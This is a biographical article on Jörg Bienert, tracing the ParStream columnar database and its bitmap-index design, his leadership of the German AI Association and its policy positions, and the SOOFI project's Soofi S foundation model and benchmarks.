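# Jörg Bienert: from ParStream co-founder to president of the German AI Association

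## Computer engineering, early jobs and ParStream, to 2015

Jörg Bienert is a German computer engineer and entrepreneur. According to Rise of AI's *Jörg Bienert*, a recent speaker biography, he is managing director of LEAM GmbH, a company that works toward large European AI models, and leads SOOFI, a project to build a European foundation model (a large AI model adaptable to many uses). He also belongs to the management of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which he co-founded and led as president until November 2025. Before that he built ParStream, a database company that the American network-equipment maker Cisco bought in 2015.

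### From Aachen to empulse

Bienert holds degrees in computer science and electrical engineering from RWTH Aachen, a technical university in western Germany, according to an older biography on the Berlin Science Week site that still introduces him as ParStream's chief technology officer. T-Systems' *Jörg Bienert*, a newer author page, gives his field of study as computer engineering. He began his career at the insurer Gerling, where he headed international IT project management. He was a manager in the German telecom strategy business at the consultancy Accenture and chief operating officer at Framfab, an e-commerce company. The older biography gives no years for these jobs. According to the author note beside eco's *Der „Homo Connectus“* (2011), a magazine article he co-wrote, he had 20 years of professional experience by November 2011, so he probably started around 1991.

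In 2007 Bienert and Michael (Mike) Hummel founded empulse GmbH in Cologne, which they ran as managing directors; the year comes from a press release that VizWorld (2010) reprinted. It was a services firm that built web portals and other software for clients and advised them on it. Nothing suggests that they planned to write a database when they started it.

### The travel-search contract

The ParStream database grew out of a 2008 contract for empulse to build a search engine for package holidays. Hummel said in A-Team Insight's 2012 *Q&A* that the engine had to search about seven billion records against 20 parameters in less than 100 milliseconds. Bienert told insideBIGDATA in 2014 that it had to search 14 billion offers in 100 milliseconds. Neither explained his count, and the catalogue may have grown between the first specification and a later one.

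Package holidays can number in the billions because each offer is a combination of several choices. To use invented round numbers, 10,000 hotels, 50 departure airports, 300 dates, ten lengths of stay and five kinds of room or board make 7.5 billion combinations.

Hummel recalled that the firm tried many existing databases, including newer "NoSQL" systems that don't use the classic table model, and that none worked. So he and Bienert began to invent their own algorithms with Norbert Heusser, whom Bienert calls the third founder, though most press reports name only Hummel and Bienert. Hummel became ParStream's chief executive and Bienert its chief technology officer.

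Sources disagree on when ParStream was founded. The founders and most reports date it to 2008. ParStream (2012) gave 2007, the year empulse was founded, in a November press release, and IT History Society gives 2011. In an author note from November 2011, eco still described ParStream as a product of empulse, so the 2011 date may refer to when the founders turned the product into a separate business.

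### How the database works

A conventional database stores a table row by row, with every detail of one holiday offer followed by every detail of the next. If it has to scan the table for holidays in Crete, it also reads prices, dates and hotel names that the query doesn't need. A columnar database stores each column together, so a query reads only the columns it needs. Similar values are also stored side by side, which makes them easier to compress. *GPU-accelerated Database Systems*, a survey by Breß, Heimel and colleagues, recommends column storage for both reasons and lists ParStream among the commercial products.

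In the eco article, Bienert and his co-author, Ekkehart Gerlach, reviewed ParStream's competitors. They noted that Vertica already stored data by column, Exasol already held everything in main memory, and Netezza used special chips in its disk controllers. They ruled out Hadoop, the free framework for spreading work over many computers, for real-time analysis. They wrote that ParStream combined the current techniques, including column storage, with an index of its own, which Hummel called the firm's "real secret sauce".

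The index is a bitmap index, which keeps a string of bits for each distinct value in a column. Each row has one bit in the string, set to 1 if the row has that value. UMass Boston's *Bitmaps for the Data Warehouse* describes bitmap indexes this way. For example, a customer choosing from eight travel offers might want Crete and all-inclusive board.

| Offer | Destination | Board | Crete | All-inclusive | Both |
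|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crete | all-inclusive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Crete | half board | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Crete | all-inclusive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Crete | all-inclusive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Madeira | half board | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Madeira | all-inclusive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Madeira | half board | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Rhodes | half board | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Crete string, read downwards, is 11110000, and the all-inclusive string is 10110100. The database combines them with a bitwise AND, which puts a 1 only where both strings have a 1. The result is 10110000, so offers 1, 3 and 4 match. The database does this without reading the text in the table, and a processor can apply the AND to 64 rows in one instruction. With more conditions, the system makes one bitmap for each and then combines them, as Stockinger and Wu (2007) explain in *Bitmap Indices for Data Warehouses*. For a range, such as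 all prices under 500 euros, it can first combine the strings for the individual prices with a bitwise OR.

The drawback is size. One uncompressed bitmap over a billion rows takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and every distinct value needs its own. Athanassoulis (2023), in course slides, gives the size of the whole index in bytes as

rows × (distinct values + 1) / 8

and works it through for a table of 10 million tweets. A yes-or-no column needs less than 4 megabytes. A column with 43,000 postcodes needs 50 gigabytes, and a column in which every tweet has its own number needs 11 terabytes, for data that fill only 76 megabytes.

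The strings are therefore compressed. Most consist almost entirely of zeros, and run-length encoding replaces each unbroken run of identical bits with its length. The Crete string becomes "four ones, four zeros". The all-inclusive string has six runs (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2), so encoding it saves no space at this scale, but it does when a run is a million bits long. The AND also takes less computation. Once the computer reads that the Crete string ends in four zeros, it can write four zeros into the result without looking at the other string.

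How well this works depends on the order of the rows. If the Crete offers had been in every other row, their string would have been 10101010, which is eight runs of one bit each. Kaser, Lemire and Aouiche found in *Histogram-Aware Sorting for Enhanced Word-Aligned Compression in Bitmap Indexes* (2008) that sorting the table first can shrink such an index to a ninth of its size and make it several times faster. ParStream called its version the High Performance Compressed Index. Hummel said it searches the compressed bitmaps very fast, but did not explain how it encodes them.

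*Method and database computer system for performing a database query*, a patent by the three founders (Bienert, Hummel and Heusser, 2020), describes a way to find out which values occur among the matching rows, and where. Suppose the customer asks which kinds of board the Crete offers have. The filter is 11110000. The system looks up one matching row, offer 1, and finds "all-inclusive". It combines the filter with the all-inclusive string to get 10110000, which identifies all three all-inclusive offers at once. It then subtracts these from the filter, leaving 01000000. The next lookup finds "half board" in offer 2, and the search stops because no offers remain after the subtraction. The search takes one round for each kind of board, so a million Crete offers with two kinds of board would still take two rounds.

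ParStream divides the work by splitting the rows across several servers. In this "shared-nothing" arrangement, each server has its own processors, memory and disks and works only on its own rows. If one server holds offers 1 to 4 and another holds 5 to 8, both run the AND at the same time. The first counts three matches, the second counts none, and only those two counts have to cross the network. Within each server, the software also spreads the query over the processor's cores. Hummel said that doubling the nodes therefore doubles throughput. That is plausible for filtering and counting, but less so for queries that must match rows on one server with rows on another.

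A rough calculation shows why the founders needed all of this at once. Checking twenty conditions against seven billion rows, with one uncompressed bitmap per condition, means reading 17.5 gigabytes. Reading that in 100 milliseconds would require 175 gigabytes a second, while the hardware figures of Breß and colleagues imply about 32 to 48 gigabytes a second for the main memory of a computer from some years later. One billion rows would require 25 gigabytes a second. Bienert's statement that the new algorithms could analyse more than a billion records on a single server is therefore believable, but the full travel catalogue needed compression, more servers, or both.

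### The speed claims

The company and its buyer published several figures.

| Year | Who gave the figure | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hummel, to VizWorld | A web-analytics query fell from about 3 minutes to 15 milliseconds; 35 times faster than the next-best columnar database |
| 2012 | Hummel, to A-Team Insight | 7 milliseconds on average for real-time bidding on Amazon's cloud; about 2 seconds for a multi-stage analysis of 10 billion records |
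| 2014 | Bienert, to insideBIGDATA | Under a second over 50 billion rows of a European retail chain's sales data; 40 times faster than the closest competitor in one customer's evaluation; import of up to 1 million records a second |
| 2015–16 | Cisco, on completing the purchase | A footprint 20 times smaller than that of competing products |

All of these speed claims come from people who were selling the product, and none of them named the competitor or described the test. The jump from 3 minutes to 15 milliseconds is a factor of 12,000, which probably has more to do with the old process than with ParStream. Hummel conceded that response times depend on the query, the structure of the data and its volume. A bitmap index works best when a query has several narrow conditions on a very long table, as in the travel search and web-analytics cases.

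In 2014 Bienert went further. He was confident that ParStream would stay the fastest engine for its purposes because mathematically there was "no better way" of analysing large datasets. This claim is hard to defend, since researchers were still finding much faster formats for compressed bitmaps at the time, and the result of Kaser and colleagues shows how much can depend on something as simple as sorting.

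He gave the most detail about CAKE, a marketing company that was ParStream's first American customer. Its Microsoft SQL servers could handle only a few million rows of its largest table. CAKE moved that table into ParStream, redirected some of its queries there, and could then analyse billions of records. Another customer, the research institute INRA, used ParStream to look for correlations between diseases and the genes of gut bacteria.

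### A database for graphics processors, at first

ParStream debuted on September 21, 2010, at a conference of the chip maker Nvidia in San Jose, and empulse presented it as the first parallel database to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The choice made sense because a GPU's many small arithmetic units carry out the same instruction on different data, which suits a bitwise AND over millions of rows.

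Two years later customers were running it on ordinary processors. Hummel said this was because standard hardware was easier and cheaper to fit into their data centres. He maintained that GPUs would benefit even more from the design and that customers could switch to them later.

There was also a technical obstacle, which Hummel did not mention. Data reach a graphics card through a connection two to three times slower than main memory, so an ordinary processor has usually finished before the data arrive on the card, as Breß and colleagues point out. They cite measurements in which graphics cards ran joins (matching the rows of two tables) two to seven times faster than ordinary processors, but selections (picking out the rows that meet a condition) two to four times slower. Selection was ParStream's core business. Keeping the data on the card permanently avoids the transfer, but even high-end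 cards in the Breß survey had no more than 16 gigabytes of memory, less than the 17.5 gigabytes of uncompressed bitmaps in the travel example.

Later research supports the idea. *GPU Acceleration of SQL Analytics on Compressed Data* (2025) presents methods that run queries on GPUs, where possible without first decompressing the data, and that outperform leading commercial systems running on ordinary processors. But *Data Path Fusion in GPU for Analytical Query Processing* (2026) describes GPU-native analysis as "elusive" in practice, because existing engines leave much of the hardware's capacity idle. In 2010 empulse thought competitors would need more than two years to catch up, but the hardware around the chip turned out to be the harder problem.

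### American money

The founders financed ParStream themselves for the first three years. Reichman (2012) reported in *Khosla leads series-A for ParStream* that income from empulse's services business paid for the early development. Business angels, wealthy individuals who invest in young firms, provided a seed round in 2011.

ParStream raised its larger sums in California. In August 2012 ParStream (2012) announced $5.6 million from a group led by Khosla Ventures that included Baker Capital, CrunchFund, Data Collective and Tola Capital. According to The Next Web's *Big data analytics startup ParStream lands $5.6m from Khosla, CrunchFund and others* (2012), the firm was then taking part in the German Silicon Valley Accelerator, which brings German start-ups to the region for three to six months. Khosla also led an $8 million round in October 2013. Richters (2013), in *Khosla leads $8m series-B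 round for ParStream*, reported that the founders had moved to the United States in 2012 and that the firm had since concentrated on North America. The American office moved from Palo Alto to Redwood City and then to Cupertino, while the developers stayed in Cologne. By April 2014 the company had 46 people.

### The sale to Cisco

In that month's interview Bienert named a market that the early publicity had hardly mentioned, the "internet of things", or networks of sensors and machines. He quoted a forecast by Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, that it would outgrow the existing internet six- to eightfold. ParStream later joined Cisco's Entrepreneurs in Residence, which Cisco (2015) described as a six-month programme of events, mentoring and joint work for young companies. On October 26, 2015, Cisco announced that it would buy ParStream.

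Cisco wanted to analyse data at the "edge" of the network, close to the machines that produce them. In its example, a power company with thousands of wind turbines would store readings in small databases near the turbines instead of sending them all to a central server. The company could then adjust each turbine quickly to wind and temperature, and still run queries across all the databases. This is the same shared-nothing design, applied to wind farms instead of server racks. A box beside a turbine has little room for hardware, which explains why Cisco emphasised ParStream's small footprint. ParStream also filled a gap, because an existing Cisco product, Connected Streaming Analytics, examined data moving through the network but did not store large amounts of history.

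Neither Cisco nor ParStream disclosed the price, so outsiders cannot tell how well the investors or the founders did. Burt (2015), in *Cisco Buying IoT Analytics Company ParStream*, reported that ParStream had raised about $14 million, which fits the two Khosla rounds.

In later biographies of Bienert, Rise of AI calls ParStream "Silicon Valley–based" and T-Systems puts its headquarters in Silicon Valley. Cisco, however, placed the company in Cologne, as ParStream itself had in November 2012. *ParStream acquired by Cisco* (2015), a notice from GP Bullhound, ParStream's financial adviser on the sale, names both Cologne and Cupertino. This is probably the fairest description, since the company had investors and American sales in California and engineering in Germany.

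Cisco announced the retirement of the standalone ParStream database in 2018, according to the entry *ParStream* in an online catalogue of database systems. Cisco told users in its retirement notice that the database's functions went into Cisco Kinetic.

Bienert's part in the sale is unclear. By October 2015 Peter Jensen was chief executive instead of Hummel, and neither Cisco's announcements nor Burt's report mentions Bienert. The April 2014 interview is the last clear evidence that he was chief technology officer. Cisco said that the ParStream team would join its Data and Analytics Group, but the available sources don't show whether he was still on that team or ever worked for Cisco. ParStream GmbH filed the founders' patent application in April 2016, after the sale, with Bienert as one of the inventors, but an inventor need not still work for the company that files.

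## Founding and leading the German AI Association, 2015 to 2025

Bienert's public biographies skip from the sale of ParStream in 2015 to the founding of the German AI Association in 2018. T-Systems writes that he "founded multiple companies" but names only ParStream. The phrase may refer to empulse and ParStream, so it's weak evidence for another start-up in those years.

By 2019 he was chief product officer of Alexander Thamm GmbH, a Munich data and AI consultancy. 1E9's *Jörg Bienert, Chief Product Officer, Alexander Thamm GmbH* gives the title, and 1E9 lists him as a speaker at its 2019 conference. He still held that post in December 2021, when he was also a partner in the firm. An undated Rise of AI profile then lists him as the firm's chief customer officer. By 2024 he had the same title at Merantix Momentum, according to Falling Walls' *Joerg Bienert*. Merantix Momentum belongs to Merantix,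 a Berlin firm that builds start-ups. Rasmus Rothe, who co-founded Merantix, sat with Bienert on the association's board.

These were his day jobs, because the presidency was unpaid. Both companies sell AI services to other businesses, and Alexander Thamm was an association member by 2018. Bienert's employers therefore stood to benefit if German industry used more AI, as he argued it should. Such an interest is normal for the head of a trade association, but it is relevant when weighing his statements.

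### Why AI companies formed an association

The German AI Association publishes under its German name, KI Bundesverband. It dates from March 16, 2018, according to Rothe's entry in its *Board of Directors*. The association has named Bienert and Rothe as founding members. Fabian Beringer sat on the board with them in June 2018 and may also have been a founder. German law normally requires at least seven members before a court registers an association, so there must have been others.

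Bienert was president almost from the start, perhaps from the first day. Munich Startup's 2018 report *AI Federal Association presents 9-point plan* already calls him chairman.

The founders explained their reasons in a KI Bundesverband position paper dated June 25, 2018, *Künstliche Intelligenz Situation und Maßnahmenkatalog* ("Artificial Intelligence: Situation and Catalogue of Measures"). They thought Germany and Europe had fallen behind other economic regions in promoting AI, and that the public swung between hype and hysteria. The companies they wanted to represent were mostly start-ups and other small firms still trying to enter the market. The association aimed to improve conditions for its members, help the rest of German business become competitive in AI, and take part in the debate about ethics.

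More than 40 members wrote the paper without pay, in 19 chapters that range from schools to car-making. It opens with a nine-point plan.

| Point | Demand | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | One connected research hub with at least 1,000 researchers, leading the world in citations | none given |
| 2. Education | Data literacy as a compulsory school subject from the third grade, in most degree courses and in training for employees | none given |
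| 3. Data | Compulsory, secure pools of open data from public bodies and companies | none given |
| 4. Finance | More money for AI start-ups and small firms from the state, the EU and private investors | €5 billion more a year |
| 5. "Moonshots" | A pan-European fund for risky breakthrough projects | €1 billion a year |
| 6. Industry | Support for joint projects between AI companies and established firms | €1 billion a year |
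| 7. Law | Time-limited rules, updated regularly with the help of AI experts, and "sandboxes" for trying out products | none given |
| 8. Public information | Campaigns about the use of personal data and about AI's benefits and risks | none given |
| 9. Society | Scenarios of AI's effects, updated as the technology advances, and a German ethics council for AI | none given |

The association justified each of the three sums differently. It wanted the general funding in point 4 to help close a gap with other countries in turning AI research into products. For point 5, it argued that most European funding, public and private, went to projects already close to the market, and it wanted a counterpart to DARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk projects. It included point 6 because its members had trouble finding customers. AI start-ups usually sell to established companies, and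 European companies took longer to buy than those elsewhere.

The sums total at least €7 billion a year, part of which was to come from private investors. In the same paper, the association estimated that federal funding for AI would be about €27 million a year from 2018 to 2021. The government's AI strategy later provided €3 billion in total, less than half of what the association had wanted for a single year.

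The paper is inconsistent on data protection, perhaps because it had more than 40 writers. The association complained that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation was unclear and partly restrictive, and that it made European AI companies less competitive. But in the chapter on public awareness, four members wanted ministries to explain the regulation's benefits to citizens, because people who control their own data may accept AI more readily.

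It is hard to tell how much of the paper is Bienert's own work. Munich Startup quotes him as saying that "society reacts with hype, hysteria, or platitudes", but the sentence comes from the paper's preface, which he signed with Beringer, Rothe and Marcus Ewald, the chairman of the association's advisory board. The quotation is therefore better evidence of what the leadership agreed on than of his own voice.

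The association also looked for allies in parliament early on. Its political advisory board had one politician each from the CDU, the SPD, the FDP, the Greens and the Left. The association asked for a seat on the Bundestag's planned commission of inquiry into AI.

### Seats on government and standards bodies

Bienert also advised the government directly as a member of the economics ministry's Young Digital Economy Advisory Board. The board advises the minister on start-ups and digital technology. Its members are founders, investors and people from established technology companies, who serve unpaid and cannot send deputies. BMWK's *Young Digital Economy Advisory Board*, a ministry web page, summarises several of the board's papers. In one, the board welcomed the government's AI strategy but urged it to spend the €3 billion quickly. In another, it argued that regulation can help or hinder start-ups,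 and that rules should encourage new business instead of stifling German digital companies with prohibitions. Bienert's association took much the same line, though nothing connects him personally with either text.

His term is hard to date, but he probably held the seat around 2021. His Rise of AI profile places it at the "BMWI", initials that the ministry used until December 2021. The profile also lists him as chief customer officer, while the association still listed him as chief product officer that month, so one of the profile's two details was probably out of date. BMWK (2022) lists ten new members whom the minister, Robert Habeck, appointed on August 1, 2022. Bienert isn't among them, but he may have stayed on, since the list covers only newcomers.

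Bienert's second appointment came on August 1, 2019, when the ministry and the German standards institute DIN set up an 18-person group to steer a roadmap for AI standards. He represented the association in the group, alongside people from Siemens, Bosch and IBM, according to DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019). Standards matter to small companies because a customer who can't judge an AI system may still trust a recognised test. In 2019 hardly any such tests existed for AI, and the association tried to fill the gap with its own label.

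### The quality seal

More than 50 companies helped put the association's quality seal into practice in 2019, according to Hannover Messe's *Quality seal for AI to reinforce ethical values*. A company that wants the seal commits to putting people's interests first when it develops and uses AI, handling data securely and in line with data protection law, and using impartial data. The companies also defined measures for each criterion.

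The company signs a voluntary undertaking, and no outside party has to check that it complies. Hannover Messe states that the seal is "no guarantee".

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, distinguishes voluntary commitments, quality seals and certification. A voluntary commitment is a promise without legal force. Anyone can design and issue a quality seal, and often several companies in an industry do so together. Certification is the strictest, because an independent body tests the product or process against recognised standards. The association's seal is therefore a voluntary commitment with a label. Customers can learn from it that a company has made certain promises, but not whether its data are impartial.

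The association could hardly have offered more, since in November 2020 Heesen and colleagues still found almost no recognised AI standards concrete enough to certify against. The federal government had meanwhile said it expected a voluntary label for low-risk AI to have an expiry date, supervision by public authorities, and penalties that a court could enforce. A signed promise to a trade association falls well short of these expectations.

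The 2019 seal seems to have faded. There is no public count of the companies that signed, and no sign that it became a common standard. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (November 2023) announced that a separate initiative, MISSION KI, would develop a new AI quality seal as a step towards common test criteria in Germany, which suggests that the earlier seal had not caught on.

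### Growth, management and money

The association's membership grew more than tenfold between June 2018 and November 2025, when Bienert's presidency ended. It had more than 50 member companies in June 2018. KI Bundesverband's undated presentation *The German AI Association in a Nutshell* reports more than 300 companies and experts. The association reported nearly 400 AI companies in August 2023, over 500 in April 2025 and over 590 in November 2025.

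Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), the association's entry in the public register of organisations that lobby the Bundestag and the federal government, supports the middle of this series. The association declared that it had 439 members at the end of 2023, including 399 companies or other organisations and 40 individuals. The 399 is consistent with the figure of "nearly 400" from that August.

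The members elect the board, which consists of entrepreneurs who work without pay. Only Bienert and Rothe stayed on after the election of November 26, 2021, as KI Bundesverband (2021) reported. Beringer and Tina Klüwer left, and Nicole Formica-Schiller, Vanessa Just and Sven Körner joined. By December 2024 Formica-Schiller and Körner had left, Robert Kilian and Annika von Mutius had joined, and Bienert and Rothe were the only remaining members of the 2018 board.

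Managing directors run the association's daily business. Vanessa Cann held this role in 2021, and Daniel Abbou held it by 2022. Stefanie Baade, who had headed the association's work in Baden-Württemberg and its project at Ipai, an AI park in Heilbronn, became Abbou's deputy in January 2024, according to KI Bundesverband's *Stefanie Baade wird stv. Geschäftsführerin* (2024). The board and the managers share the public role. Bienert commented on government plans in press statements, while Abbou answered the Bundestag's digital committee on the EU AI Act in September 2022. The register lists all five board members and both managers as lobbyists.

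The association's main source of income is membership fees. For 2023 it declared between €1 and €10,000 of spending on lobbying, and lobbying staff equivalent to 0.75 full-time posts. These figures are hard to reconcile, since three-quarters of a full-time salary in Berlin would cost several times €10,000. Unpaid board members may account for part of the 0.75, or another body may pay the salaries. The association also lobbies through a wholly owned subsidiary, its Academy for Artificial Intelligence, which has its own register entry. The declared sum is therefore a poor measure of the association's total lobbying, although even a much larger sum would be modest for a national industry body.

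Lobbyregister also lists what the association wanted from the government in 2024, including an "AI voucher", a subsidy to make it less risky for established companies, especially medium-sized ones, to try products from German AI firms. This was a new form of point 6 of the 2018 plan, as members still had trouble selling to traditional industry six years later.

### Bienert's positions on German AI policy

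After the 2021 election, Bienert called AI one of the most important technologies of the future and complained that Germany still made little use of it. He wanted more openness to innovation in business, politics and society.

In his later comments on government plans, he usually welcomes the goals and then asks for funding or faster action. On July 27, 2022, in a statement published by KI Bundesverband, he praised the cabinet's start-up strategy as "a comprehensive plan of action" for entrepreneurship. The association had been much less enthusiastic about the government's draft digital strategy earlier that month. In a statement not attributed to any individual, it said the draft offered "a little more of the previous tools", split into many separate measures.

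When the research ministry presented an action plan for AI in August 2023, Bienert responded that Germany urgently needed more supercomputers to develop and train large AI models. He welcomed the ministry's decision to make this a priority, but warned that AI "made in Germany" would stay limited unless enough money arrived soon. The emphasis had changed since the 2018 plan, whose largest sum was for start-up finance and whose nine points didn't mention computing power. By 2023 the association was promoting its LEAM initiative for large AI models, which need a great deal of hardware.

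The association criticized the government more sharply in its part of the same statement. KI Bundesverband (2023) noted that the government had raised the budget of its AI strategy from €3 billion to €5 billion in 2020 but had spent only €1.28 billion, about a quarter, by May 2023. The draft budget for 2024 contained further cuts. The association also objected to spreading money thinly over many small measures in different ministries, and wanted a few large projects that would attract research, industry and start-ups. Its point about slow spending is its strongest argument from these years, because the government was falling short of its own promises. The same point weakens the case for the very large sums of 2018, since a government that can't spend €5 billion on time may not need a bigger budget first.

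On April 9, 2025, the conservative parties and the SPD finished negotiating a coalition agreement. In a statement from KI Bundesverband (2025), Bienert praised its plans to expand AI infrastructure and make the state an "anchor customer" of the digital economy. An anchor customer buys early and reliably, which gives a young company income and a reference to show other buyers. Bienert wanted measures to follow quickly so that Germany could reach digital sovereignty, the ability to build and control its own digital technology. Abbou, quoted separately, was slightly more combative, saying the association would measure the next government by its promises.

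### The EU AI Act

The largest dispute of his presidency was over the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. The association made its objections in position papers and through Abbou. Bienert shared responsibility for them as president, but they are not evidence of how he would have put them himself. In March 2023 KI Bundesverband warned that the draft "will seriously negatively affect the European AI ecosystem" and could put European companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. In presenting a survey on the law's likely impact, it added that if Europe chose to limit its own innovative power in this way, it would also have to think about substantial support for companies.

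The association accepted some regulation. In 2018 it asked for sandboxes and regularly updated rules, and after the AI Act passed it concentrated on how Germany would apply the law. In 2024 it asked for a lean system with clear responsibilities among the authorities. It wanted to spare start-ups and small firms double regulation, which could arise if, for example, a maker of medical software had to prove the same thing under two laws. It also worried about slow approval, since a model may be out of date before an authority has finished reviewing it. The association was more critical of the EU's proposed rules for AI liability. It opposed making developers pay for damage that was not their fault and wanted limits on what they would have to disclose.

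Supporters of the law answer that it can help AI companies as well as restrain them. LVR, a regional public body in the Rhineland, describes the law's aims as promoting innovation and strengthening trust in AI while protecting fundamental rights, democracy and safety. Before the Commission published its draft, Heesen and colleagues had argued that people and companies are more willing to use AI when they can trust it, and that regulation can create that trust. If they are right, the law could ease the reluctance Bienert complained about in 2021. They also thought that most AI systems, such as spam filters, were harmless and that only critical uses needed close checks. But they conceded that certification can keep start-ups and small firms out of a market, which was the association's main fear. A start-up with one product can't spread the cost of compliance over many products, as a large company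 can.

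## From the presidency to building foundation models, 2021 to 2026

The association's 2018 plan focused on money, data and customers for AI companies. Four years later, the association was also helping to build AI models. Training a foundation model is expensive and adapting an existing one is fairly cheap, so small firms usually build on models trained by others. At the start of 2022, the best-known foundation model was GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI.

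### OpenGPT-X and LEAM

In January 2022, ten German organisations from business, science and the media launched OpenGPT-X, which the KI Bundesverband called "the European answer to GPT-3". Fraunhofer institutes led it, the association was a partner, and the economics ministry contributed about €15 million. The grant came from a €117 million funding competition for projects linked to Gaia-X, a European plan for shared data infrastructure.

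The project's main product was Teuken-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model for the official EU languages, with a large share of non-English data and a multilingual tokenizer. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces a model reads. One made for English tends to cut German words into more pieces, which makes German text slower and more expensive to process. Part of the team later moved to SOOFI, whose three technical leads (Mehdi Ali, Michael Fromm and Max Lübbering) were all among Teuken's authors.

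The association's broader campaign for Large European AI Models (LEAM) was under way by March 2022. The association then signed a partnership with the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which presents itself as a European DARPA, something the association had asked for in 2018. They agreed to work together on LEAM, and the association joined the initiative's "Moonshot Committees".

Bienert was president throughout, so he shared responsibility for the association's decisions to join OpenGPT-X and promote LEAM. There is no evidence that he worked on the technology. His documented role was political. In August 2023, for example, he pressed the government for supercomputers.

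LEAM later also became a company, LEAM GmbH, and Bienert is its managing director. T-Systems treats the company and the "Center for Sovereign AI" as the same thing, so the Center is probably the company's public name. It isn't clear when either was set up, but both existed by 2026.

### The change of president

On November 28, 2025, KI Bundesverband (2025) announced that its members had elected Rasmus Rothe president for a term running to 2028. Bienert and Vanessa Just, the board member for finance, became deputy managing directors.

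Rise of AI gives Bienert a higher title, co-managing director, but the association's June 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister supports the lower title of deputy. The entry lists Daniel Abbou as the only managing director, and Bienert is neither among the people who can legally represent the association nor among the seven who lobby for it. The association had called Just its deputy managing director two weeks earlier, and she is missing from both lists too, so Bienert's absence probably reflects a deputy's rank rather than his departure.

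At the same meeting, the members opened the association to companies that use AI in their main business but don't sell it. Such a company needs an AI department with at least ten full-time employees, according to KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). The first 15 to join included the engine maker Deutz, the coffee retailer Tchibo and Exasol, a database company that Bienert had once compared with ParStream. The association now admits the kind of companies that its members had struggled to win as customers since 2018.

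### SOOFI's partners and money

The association coordinates SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), and a press release of June 17 names Bienert as the person responsible (Soofi, 2026). He runs the consortium. In the technical report, Droste and colleagues list him among 12 advisers, separately from the people who built the model.

The research partners are TU Darmstadt, the L3S Research Center in Hanover, the University of Würzburg, the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, DFKI (Germany's national AI research centre) and two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS. Two companies, ellamind and Merantix Momentum, also take part.

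The economics ministry contributed about €20 million, according to *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026). The money is part of a European cloud computing programme, and the EU finances it through its NextGenerationEU fund. Leibniz University Hannover awarded the computing contract to Deutsche Telekom. TelecomDrive's *Telekom trains the language model of the future in its AI factory* puts the contract in the tens of millions of euros, so computing may account for much of the public money.

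Bienert has ties to two of the organisations involved. He used to work for Merantix Momentum, which belongs to the firm that Rothe co-founded, and T-Systems, Telekom's IT arm, hosts an author page for him. None of this shows that either company got favourable treatment, and it was the university that chose Telekom. But the association coordinates a publicly funded project that includes a company linked to its president, so the project needs clear rules on who decides what.

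### How the consortium built Soofi S

TelecomDrive describes a planned model of around 100 billion parameters. The consortium started with a smaller one, Soofi S, which has 31.6 billion. It trained Soofi S between March 24 and May 13, 2026, in Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich. In their technical report, Droste and colleagues give figures of up to 512 Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about 253,000 processor-hours. Ermisch gives 1,024 processors, but the technical report is more reliable here because it breaks its figure down into 64 machines with eight processors each. At an assumed price of €4 per processor-hour, the run would have cost about €1 million, a small part of the computing contract.

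Soofi S is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only about 3.2 billion of its parameters for each token. In each of its 23 expert layers, a router picks six of 128 small networks for every token, and two more always run. The model can store more knowledge than a three-billion-parameter model but needs about as much computation.

Soofi S also needs less memory for long texts. An ordinary language model stores data about every earlier token in every layer and must read all of it to produce each new token. In Soofi S, only six of the 52 layers store this data, which takes up about 6 kilobytes per token. Another 23, called Mamba-2 layers, compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. For 32 users with 40,000 tokens each, the stored data comes to about 8 gigabytes. The conventional models in the comparison need 11 to 53 times as much. In that setting, Soofi S produced about 4,820 tokens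 a second on one processor, 9.2 times as many as Ministral 3 14B from the French company Mistral.

The consortium took this design unchanged from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, for which efficient software already existed. It trained the model from scratch on about 27 trillion tokens in three phases. The first used 20 trillion tokens from a broad mix of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The second used about 6.6 trillion tokens from better sources, and a short third phase trained the model to handle documents of up to a million tokens.

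German made up 7.2% of the first phase and 15.3% of the second. In Nvidia's recipe, all languages other than English together make up about 5%. Good German text is scarce, so the team repeated the best-rated tenth of one web collection more than eight times and added machine translations from English. It also licensed the Genios archive, which contains 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications.

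The model is only partly independent of the United States. Nvidia supplied the chips, the design and the training software, and its web collections alone made up about half of the training data in the first phase. Germany controls the finished model and where it runs, so a foreign government couldn't switch it off, but restrictions on chip exports could delay its successor.

### What the tests found

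Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S with 15 other base models, meaning models that have not been trained as chat assistants. The table gives average scores in percent for the main ones. "Fully open" means the developers disclose the training data or recipe as well as the finished model.

| Model | Fully open | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | no | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 79.0 | 85.1 |
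| Ministral 3 14B | no | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Soofi S | promised | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | no | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Apertus 70B | yes | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | yes | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| Alia 40B | yes | 66.7 | 74.9 |

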